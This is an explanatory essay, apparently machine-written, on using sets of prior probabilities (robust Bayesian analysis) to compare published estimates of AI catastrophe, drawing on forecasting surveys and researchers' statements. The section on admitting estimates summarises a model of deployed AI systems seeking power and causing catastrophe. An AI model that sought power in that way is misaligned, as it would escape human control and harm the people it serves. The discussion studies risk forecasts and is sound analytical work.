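# Which published estimates of AI danger should bound a set of prior probabilities

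## Why use a set of probabilities, and what decision it serves

Robust Bayesian analysis is a branch of statistics for problems where people don't agree on a single prior probability. The analyst uses a set of probabilities for the same event, called the credal set, and looks for conclusions that hold for every probability in the set. AI danger is such a problem, since published probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from zero to near certainty. Governments have to make policy despite this disagreement.

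Suppose a regulator must either restrict a new AI system or let it run. One respected source puts the probability that the system will cause a disaster at 0.1%, and another, equally respected, puts it at 5%. (Both numbers are hypothetical.) Before trying to find out which source is right or averaging the two estimates, the regulator should work out how probable a disaster would have to be to justify restriction, because the disagreement may not matter.

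### The threshold for precaution

A probability p measures how likely an event is on a scale from 0 to 1. The odds of the event are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19, and 0.1% equals odds of 1 to 999.

The regulator can make two mistakes. A false alarm is the restriction of a system that would have done no harm; call its cost F. A miss is the release of a system that goes on to cause a disaster; call its cost M. Both costs are measured against the right choice in the same circumstances, so the right choice costs nothing. Restriction is a mistake only if the system is safe, which has probability 1−p, so its expected cost is (1−p)F. Letting the system run is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Restriction is the better choice when

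pM > (1−p)F, or equivalently p/(1−p) > F/M.

Precaution is worthwhile when the odds of danger exceed F/M, where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss.

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 99, the threshold for restricting the system is odds of 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%. With the 0.1% estimate, restricting the system has an expected loss of 0.999 and letting it run has an expected loss of 0.099, so the regulator should let it run. With the 5% estimate, the expected losses are 0.95 and 4.95, so the regulator should restrict it.

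The disagreement between the two sources affects the decision only when the threshold lies between their estimates. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall just below 0.1% and both estimates would support restriction. If a miss were only 10 times as bad, the threshold would be about 9% and both would support letting the system run.

M counts only the harm that restriction would prevent. If restriction would avert half of the disaster, M drops from 99 to 49.5 and the threshold rises to almost 2%. People may dispute the size of the losses as much as the probabilities, but the calculations here hold the losses fixed to isolate the effect of the probabilities.

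### What a set expresses that an average does not

If the regulator averages the two sources, the policy depends on which averaging formula is used. The ordinary mean of 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, which is above the threshold, so the regulator restricts the system. The geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product) is about 1 to 138, a probability of 0.72%, which is below the threshold, so the regulator lets the system run. Neither source gives a reason to prefer one formula to the other.

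A credal set keeps both figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one complete and precise opinion and the whole committee represents the state of belief. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability any member gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. In the example, disaster has a lower probability of 0.1% and an upper probability of 5%, so the absence of disaster has a lower probability of 95% and an upper probability of 99.9%.

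Analysts often replace the set of admitted estimates with its hull, the smallest interval that contains them all, which here is every probability from 0.1% to 5%. This does not affect a choice between two actions, because the difference between their expected costs, pM − (1−p)F, is linear in p. If both ends of the interval favour the same action, so does every point between them.

The width of the set is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper odds to the lower odds. A width of 1 means a tenfold range, and a width of 2 means a hundredfold range. In the example, the upper odds are 52.6 times the lower odds, so the width is 1.72.

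A set can also record how much evidence lies behind a belief. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. A person restricted to a single number will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. A person using sets can give 0.5 for the first and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single probabilities point out that the two beliefs still respond differently to evidence, since one more toss barely changes the first and changes the second a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this under the name of resiliency. But resiliency gives no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin, as many people do.

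The width of a set of probabilities is a poor measure of how much evidence exists. A set can be wide because there is little evidence, or because there is plenty of evidence that conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. A wide range of AI forecasts could have either cause.

Averaging experts' probabilities can also make two hazards appear related when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts each regard two hazards as independent. One gives each hazard a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each a probability of 2/3. The average gives each hazard a probability of 1/2, but it gives the two together a probability of 5/18, where independence would require 1/4.

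A credal set assigns no weights to the probabilities in it, and its midpoint has no special standing. Treating it as a probability distribution over probabilities would add weights and reduce the set to an average. If the regulator gave a weight of one half to each source, for example, the overall probability of disaster would be 2.55%, and the regulator would have to act exactly as someone who had believed 2.55% all along. Any other weights would also produce a single number.

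### Good, Berger and Levi

Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits the idea of a class of priors to the mathematician I. J. Good. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Good thought that people can usually make only comparative judgements, such as that one event is more likely than another, and that these confine most subjective probabilities to an interval.

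The statistician James Berger revived the idea in 1984 and gave the robust Bayesian view its foundations. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, he describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes a stricter formulation by Berger, that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and model of the data would lead to approximately the same answer.

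A statistician chooses a class of priors, computes the posterior for each, and looks at the range. Sivaganesan considers a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test and asks whether the child's true ability is above 100. As the prior varies over a class close to the original one, the posterior probability that it is ranges only from 0.89 to 0.91. Nobody needs to settle which of those priors is correct, because they all lead to nearly the same conclusion. The regulator is in a worse position, because some probabilities in the set are above the threshold and others are below it.

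Robust Bayesians can regard the set as a practical device for checking a single prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi goes further. His *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) separates two views. On the first, each person has a definite probability in mind but cannot read it off exactly. Levi calls such probabilities imprecise, and he calls this the "black box" view, borrowing a metaphor from Good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* doubts that Good held it. On the second view, which Levi defends, there may be no single right probability to read off, and he calls such probabilities indeterminate. A person can see their own opinion clearly, and that opinion may be that the evidence does not warrant a number. Levi holds that this would apply even to a superhuman reasoner.

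The difference affects what people may rationally do, as Levi shows with an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black when either bet could win $100. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. No single probability of black fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies that black is likelier than red. On the black-box view, one of the choices must therefore be a mistake. Levi's set contains every probability of black from 0 to 2/3. In both choices, each bet is best according to some probability in the set, and a rational person may choose either one.

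The black-box view implies that the regulator can find a single probability, if necessary by careful questioning. On Levi's view, the range may accurately report what the evidence supports, and only better evidence could justify narrowing it. Levi also thought that an individual can be torn between rival opinions, as a committee can, and that the set should include every weighted average of those opinions because each is a possible resolution. For a single event, this gives the hull, which is the full interval from the lowest probability to the highest. The argument for including the averages is weak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but including them makes little difference to a choice between two actions.

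### What evidence does to the set

Suppose now that the regulator orders a safety test and the system fails it. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the result is if the danger is real than if it is not. If dangerous systems fail the test 50% of the time and safe ones 5% of the time, a failure has a λ of 10.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of danger as p times the probability of the result under danger, divided by the overall probability of the result. The new probability of safety is 1−p times the probability of the result under safety, divided by the same overall probability. When one divides the first expression by the second, the common term cancels and leaves

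new odds = λ × old odds.

The standard way to update a credal set is to update each member separately. If all members accept the same λ, evidence multiplies every odds figure in the set by the same number. The upper odds become λ times their old value and so do the lower odds, so their ratio stays as it was. The interval moves and its width does not change. Here is the regulator's set, with its width of 1.72, after evidence of various strengths:

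| Likelihood ratio λ | Lower probability | Upper probability | Better action at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.10% | 5.0% | members disagree |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 0.52% | let it run |
| 10 | 0.99% | 34.5% | members disagree |
| 20 | 2.0% | 51.3% | restrict |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.98% | restrict |

Shared evidence cannot bring the members of the set closer together in odds. The two sources stay a factor of 52.6 apart, even as the gap between them in percentage points grows from about 5 to almost 50 and then shrinks to less than 1. Evidence can still settle the decision by moving the whole set across the threshold. A likelihood ratio of 20 does so here, but a ratio of 10 falls just short.

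The result holds for a yes-or-no event with agreed likelihoods. A related result for quantities with many possible values uses density-ratio classes, which bound the relative weights a prior may give to different values. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes how updating multiplies the lower and upper bounds of such a class by the same likelihood.

Agreement about the likelihoods is the condition more likely to fail. If the source at 0.1% gives the failed test a likelihood ratio of 2 and the source at 5% gives it a ratio of 20, the width in base-10 log odds grows by 1, to 2.72. If the ratios are swapped, the width shrinks by 1.

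An extreme case is dilation, in which evidence widens a set that was narrow before. Suppose you know nothing about a claim. Someone who knows whether it is true takes a fair coin, paints it so that you can't tell heads from tails, and writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with the true statement on heads. Before the toss, every member of your credal set gives heads a probability of one half. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. Members that gave the claim a probability of 1 now give heads a probability of 1, and members that gave the claim 0 now give heads 0. The set for heads now runs from 0 to 1 because its members implied opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

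### Which priors belong in the set

The regulator has to choose which sources belong in the set before doing any of this arithmetic, and that choice can change the decision. The regulator restricts the system if the source at 0.1% is left out, and lets it run if the source at 5% is left out. Lavine wants a class that holds almost all of the reasonable priors and almost none of the unreasonable ones, but concedes that its bounds may be hard to fix in advance. Lavine suggests trying various reasonable bounds to see whether the answers stay close together, which helps only if people already agree on which bounds are reasonable.

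*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) also distinguishes two standards for a set of priors. In a "class of reasonable priors", every member has to be defensible as somebody's actual belief, while in a "reasonable class of priors", the lower and upper probabilities matter and no individual member has to be believable. A forecast of near certainty that few experts find credible would fail the first standard but might be included under the second. The robust Bayesian method does not determine which published estimates of AI danger should bound the set.

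## What the published estimates measure and how far apart they are

All the probabilities in a credal set must refer to the same event, but published estimates of AI danger often refer to different ones. Some forecasters have estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, and others the chance that it kills a tenth of humanity or causes $100 billion of damage. Some looked five years ahead, some to 2100, and some gave no date. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, written by the compiler of a database of such estimates, compares them but cautions that most are not directly comparable.

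### The forecasting panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For LEAP, the institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

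The institute also asked for probabilities assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. With slow progress, the experts' medians were 0.08% for 2030, 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100. With rapid progress, they were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

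LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. Of its 277 experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put almost the same question to AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. On 10 September these were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

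LEAP and AIRO are not fully independent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each AIRO model searches the web and reads sources before it submits a probability, so it can read what human forecasters have published, including LEAP's results.

### Two surveys with other events

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, surveyed the people who planned to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

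The question did not mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from nuclear war and other effects of a collapse of civilisation. The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, although respondents gave the two very different probabilities. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and some excluded futures in which AI systems are in charge but human values still shape what happens. The 25% is therefore a median of answers to several different questions, given by people who mostly work on these risks because they already take them seriously.

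A much larger survey used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts, who came from 37 countries (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026), rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They gave the highest probability of a catastrophic outcome, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and cyber-offence.

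In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy, so an outcome could qualify without killing anyone. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The death toll in LEAP's question is about 800 times the one in the Delphi study.

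Saeri and colleagues note that experts using this scale may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the different harms at each level may not be equally bad. Their figures are averages of the experts' probabilities for a business-as-usual scenario, in which nobody introduces further measures against AI risks.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The article left out that financial losses could also count as a catastrophe, which made the threshold for a catastrophe look higher than it was. A reader who took the figure from the article would place it far too close to estimates of mass death.

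### What people in the field have said in public

Individual statements are usually vaguer than survey answers. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". A year later the Forecasting Research Institute cited this answer as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That reading is understandable given the question, but Amodei's quoted words don't mention extinction or specify a time frame.

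Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The estimate concerns future systems. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*.

Later in September 2026, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He gave no time frame there. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of the development of AI smarter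 than humans. Irving states the event clearly but doesn't specify a period.

Hubinger and Nanda each gave a minimum, so their actual estimates could be anywhere above it. A minimum can show that someone disagrees with a low estimate, but it cannot set the upper end of an interval.

It is also unclear how literally to take such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gives a figure of 10% to 20%. In an interview quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), he added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) suggests that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, they may be closer to holding a wide set of probabilities than a single probability of 10%.

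### The tournament of 2022 and the collaboration of 2023

The best-documented disagreement about AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various threats to humanity, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT.

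The superforecasters and AI experts differed by a far larger factor about the near future than about 2100. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, a 200-fold difference. For 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%. The width of the gap, in orders of magnitude, shrinks from 2.3 for 2030 to 1.57 for 2050 and 0.91 for 2100.

Secondary accounts often leave out one of the groups. For example, Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' estimate. The superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth as high.

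*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a project that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were domain experts concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

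Over two months of argument, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap between the medians by less than a tenth, from 2.52 to 2.32 in base-10 log-odds. Not all of that change came from the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

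Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, misaligned AI causing the loss of half the human population, or AI causing average human well-being to fall below 4 on a scale of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, a width of only 0.19. The concerned participants placed most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. The same 22 people answered both questions, so the distance between the groups depended heavily on the event and the period.

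| Source | Date | Respondents | Event | Central figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| AIRO | September 2026 | 4 AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 attendees | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% by 2100 |
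| Delphi study | late 2025 | 272 experts | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | up to 21.5% for a single risk by late 2030 |
| Adversarial collaboration | April–May 2023 | 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | extinction or unrecoverable collapse because of AI | 0.12% and 20% by 2100 |
| XPT | June–October 2022 | superforecasters, AI experts | extinction because of AI | 0.38% and 3% by 2100 |

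### Why these figures cannot share an interval

Suppose the regulator from the earlier example collects recent figures without regard to what they measure. The hull runs from LEAP's 0.3% to Irving's 50%, with a width of 2.5. This interval does not show that anyone disagrees, because one person could consistently think that AI has a 0.3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 and a 50% chance of killing everyone eventually.

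The regulator also could not use an interval that mixes estimates of a $100 billion loss with estimates of the end of humanity. The threshold for precaution depends on how bad it would be to miss a real danger, and these two outcomes give very different thresholds, so there is no single threshold to compare with the interval.

Estimates depend heavily on the event being forecast. In a single LEAP survey, the experts' median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and 2% for the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2050. The odds differ by a factor of 80, a width of 1.9 in log10 odds. This is twice the width between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT on extinction by 2100.

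Some estimates of different events can be compared without conversion, because if one event always counts as another, the second must be at least as probable. Extinction always meets LEAP's 10% death threshold, since everyone alive five years before the end dies within that period. Anyone who gives extinction within a decade a probability above 10%, as Hubinger does, must therefore also give LEAP's catastrophe by 2050 more than 10%, provided that both estimates use the same standard for attributing deaths to AI. Likewise, anyone who accepts LEAP's 5% for 2100 can give extinction by then a probability of at most 5%.

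The Summit survey's event can't be treated this way, because neither it nor LEAP's event includes the other. Humanity could permanently lose control without mass deaths, or lose a tenth of its population and fully recover. Logic alone therefore doesn't limit how the Summit's 25% should compare with LEAP's 5%. Both figures are upper bounds on the probability of extinction.

Converting an estimate from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. The simplest is that the yearly risk stays the same. LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 would then grow to about 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, close to the 2% and 5% that the experts gave. Under the same assumption, the XPT superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 would grow to only about 0.001% by 2100, but they gave 0.38%, roughly 400 times as much. They thought human-level AI was unlikely before 2050, so they placed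 nearly all of the danger late in the century. In AIRO, the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050 and then falls by about half.

No general formula can convert Hubinger's estimate of 10% by 2036 into an estimate for 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, the estimate for 2100 would be about 54%. But Hubinger may well think that most of the danger lies in the next decade and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives, in which case the estimate for 2100 could be only slightly above 10%.

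LEAP's 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress by 2100 are conditional estimates, so one expert could hold both, together with an overall estimate of 5%. If the two scenarios covered every possibility and the medians behaved like one person's beliefs, the 5% would imply a probability of 3/8 for rapid progress, because 3/8 × 10% + 5/8 × 2% = 5%. But progress could also fall between the two. A set that ran from 2% to 10% would describe the effect of AI progress on risk, not a disagreement about risk. It would be useful to someone who did not know how fast AI would advance. The Delphi study's business-as-usual estimates are also conditional, and its experts gave lower probabilities when they assumed practical safety measures.

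Even when the question is identical, the published number depends on which statistic is used to summarise the answers. The Summit survey had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, because a minority of very high answers pulled the mean upwards. LEAP and AIRO publish medians, while the Delphi study publishes means. Saeri and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5%. This interval shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average. It would narrow if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as strongly, so it should not be used as the range of their opinions.

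The format of a question can matter more than any of this. In a test that accompanied the XPT, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When the researchers asked for odds and supplied examples of very unlikely events, the median fell below 1 in 10 million. Specialists are probably less easily swayed, but figures elicited in different ways still need to be compared with caution.

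### One conversion, step by step

The LEAP and XPT figures for 2100 come from the same institute and have the same horizon, so only the event has to be converted. Extinction is a special case of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, and so

probability of extinction = probability of catastrophe × probability that a catastrophe becomes extinction.

LEAP gives 5% for the first factor. The XPT gives a rough value for the second. Its superforecasters' median estimates were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction. Dividing 0.38 by 2.13 gives 0.178, which suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Multiplying 0.178 by 5% gives 0.89%.

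This result depends on several assumptions:

- Both surveys hold AI responsible for the same disasters. LEAP counts catastrophes that AI directly causes, and a forecaster might judge an AI-assisted war differently in one survey than in the other.
- The experts of 2026 would accept the 18% that the superforecasters implied in 2022. Many superforecasters doubted that AI could or would hunt down the last survivors in remote places, and an expert who expects a hostile superintelligence may not share that doubt.
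- Medians can be multiplied and divided as if they were one person's probabilities. This is not true in general, because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.
- The different starting dates do not matter. This is the safest assumption, since no such catastrophe occurred between 2022 and 2026.
- Neither figure depends on a particular speed of AI progress. This holds for LEAP's 5% but would not hold for its 2% or 10%.

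Applying the same factor to AIRO's 12.3% gives 2.2%. The conversion reduces the width of the interval between LEAP and AIRO from 0.43 to 0.40. Multiplying small probabilities by a common factor moves an interval but barely changes its width, much as shared evidence moves a set of probabilities without narrowing it.

Uncertainty about the conversion factor widens the set. If anywhere from 5% to 50% of catastrophes might end in extinction, LEAP's figure could become as low as 0.25% and AIRO's as high as 6.2%. The width is then 1.42, which is 1 more than with a single factor, because the factor's range is tenfold. An analyst who uses only one of the possible factors will produce a set that is too narrow.

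The converted LEAP figure of 0.89% is lower than the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because the LEAP panel includes many economists and policy researchers, and the conversion uses a factor taken from superforecasters. The LEAP median would convert to 3% if the factor were 60%.

### Two sets for the XPT question

The XPT question on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is especially useful because the individual answers are public, so readers can see the spread of opinion as well as the medians. Everyone answered the same question within the same few months, so the answers need no conversion. Two credal sets built on these answers serve as running examples from here on. They reflect opinion at the time of the XPT, not in 2026.

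| Set | Lower probability | Upper probability | Lower odds | Upper odds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.38% | 3% | 1 to 262 | 1 to 32 | 0.91 |
| Wide | 0.0000945% | 37% | 1 to 1,058,000 | 1 to 1.7 | 5.8 |

The narrow set runs from the superforecasters' median to the AI experts' median. The upper odds are 8.1 times the lower odds, a difference of 0.91 in base-10 log odds. The set covers the disagreement between the two groups' medians but not the disagreement within each group.

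The wide set runs from about 1 in a million to 37%, the 5th and 95th percentiles of individual answers. Its upper odds are about 621,000 times its lower odds. An independent analyst calculated these percentiles from the tournament's data after leaving out seven answers of exactly zero, which would have made that ratio infinite.

The percentiles pool superforecasters with domain experts, so they do not describe the spread among AI experts alone. The tournament's experts also included specialists in nuclear weapons and in existential risk generally, and the analyst's description of the pool, "domain experts and superforecasters", does not make clear whether it includes them. Pooling matters most at the lower end, because nearly all of the AI experts gave answers above 1 in 1,000, while many of the superforecasters' answers were far smaller. A set built from AI experts' answers alone would probably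 have a much higher lower bound.

The priors in the narrow set lead to different decisions about precaution only if a miss is between 32 and 262 times as bad as a false alarm, while for the wide set the range is from 1.7 to about a million times.

### How far apart the 2026 figures are

On the question that LEAP and AIRO share, the central figures of 2026 are closer together than the two medians of 2022:

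| Figures compared | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP and AIRO, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.20 |
| LEAP and AIRO, by 2050 | 2% | 6% | 0.50 |
| LEAP and AIRO, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% | 0.43 |
| The four AIRO models, by 2050 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.73 |
| XPT medians, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.91 |
| Sceptics and concerned, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 2.32 |

The LEAP and AIRO estimates for 2100 are more than 7 percentage points apart, while the XPT medians are 2.6 points apart. But the XPT medians are much further apart in odds, differing by a factor of 8.1 compared with 2.7 for LEAP and AIRO. The odds matter here because the threshold for precaution is a ratio of losses.

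These estimates do not establish that opinion has converged since 2022. LEAP and AIRO come from the same institute, and the AI models can read the human forecasts. The event is also different, and people who disagree about extinction may agree more about smaller catastrophes. Most importantly, these are medians, and the XPT medians were less than one unit apart even though individual answers in the same tournament spanned almost six.

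Adding the public statements widens the range. Hubinger's estimate implies more than 10% for LEAP's catastrophe by 2050, where the LEAP median is 2%, so the width between them is at least 0.74. If Irving's 50% refers to the period up to 2100, it implies at least 50% for LEAP's catastrophe by that date. The width between this and LEAP's 5% is at least 1.28, three times the width between LEAP and AIRO. For extinction itself, where LEAP's converted figure is 0.89%, the width between Irving and LEAP would be about 2. The width of a set for 2026 therefore depends less on the exact medians than on whether the set may include a single researcher's estimate alongside a panel's median.

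## Rules for admitting an estimate to the set

Once the estimates refer to the same event, the analyst still has to decide which of them to admit. On the XPT question about human extinction by 2100, six candidate rules give very different results:

| Rule | Result for the XPT question | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Every published estimate | 0 to 92% | infinite, or 12.1 without the zeros |
| Group medians only | 0.38% to 3% | 0.91 |
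| Trimmed range, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.0000945% to 37% | 5.8 |
| One estimate per argument or model | no set, since forecasters did not put numbers on separate arguments | none |
| One estimate per scenario | incomplete: 1% to 6% if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 0.80 |
| Whatever shared evidence cannot rule out | almost everything between 0 and 1 | no limit |

### What each rule takes in

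Admitting every published estimate requires no judgement about quality. Of 163 XPT answers, the highest was about 92%, seven were exactly zero, and the lowest nonzero answer was 1 in 100 billion. Even without the zeros, the estimates in this set all lead to the same decision about precaution only if a miss is more than 100 billion times as bad as a false alarm, or less than about 9% as bad, and hardly any real decision meets either condition. The rule also treats a typing error the same as an estimate based on months of work. An analyst who removes only the zeros is already judging quality, and needs a reason not to remove other estimates.

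Admitting only group medians prevents any single eccentric answer from moving the set far, but it discards the disagreement inside each group, which can be larger than the disagreement between groups. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to figures cited in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). That range has a width of 1.74, almost twice the width between the two medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, at least four times the upper end of the set.

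Medians also depend on who answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives separate figures for the participants who also completed a survey after the tournament. Their medians on the same question were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. Using this subgroup lowers both ends of the set by a third or more, even though no participant has changed their forecast.

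A trimmed range keeps most of the disagreement and drops the most extreme answers at each end. The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and some analysts would vary it with the stakes. The range also depends on how many people give each answer. If 1,500 more forecasters had joined the XPT and all answered 1%, which was about the median of its 156 non-zero answers, the 5th and 95th percentiles would both be 1%, even though the original forecasters still disagreed. The real pool had a milder form of this problem, since it contained 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts.

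Another option is to sort the estimates by the reasoning behind them and admit one for each distinct argument or model. Ten people who take their argument from the same book would then count once. This is hard to do with the XPT because each forecaster weighed several questions and gave one probability. According to Hadshar's summary, the teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means and the incentive to kill everyone, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would be misaligned with human ones, and whether people would hand it power.

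Explicit models do exist outside the tournament. One, by Joseph Carlsmith, multiplies a chain of probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of seeking power
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive
- 65% that some of the deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways, for example by causing over $1 trillion of damage

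The product is about 14%, and Carlsmith's figure for the final catastrophe is 5% by 2070. Hadshar lists it beside Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120. The two estimates would have to be converted to a common date and event, but as they stand they differ by a factor of 10,000 (4 units of width), so admitting few estimates does not guarantee a narrow set.

A set can also hold one estimate per scenario, such as LEAP's 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If these are the only possibilities and w is the probability of rapid progress, the overall probability is

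10% × w + 2% × (1−w).

A regulator who knows nothing about w must let it range from 0 to 1, so the interval runs from 2% to 10%, a width of 0.74. Any knowledge of w narrows the interval. If w lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.8%, a width of 0.29. Both intervals leave out the experts' disagreement within each scenario, because each scenario contributes only a median.

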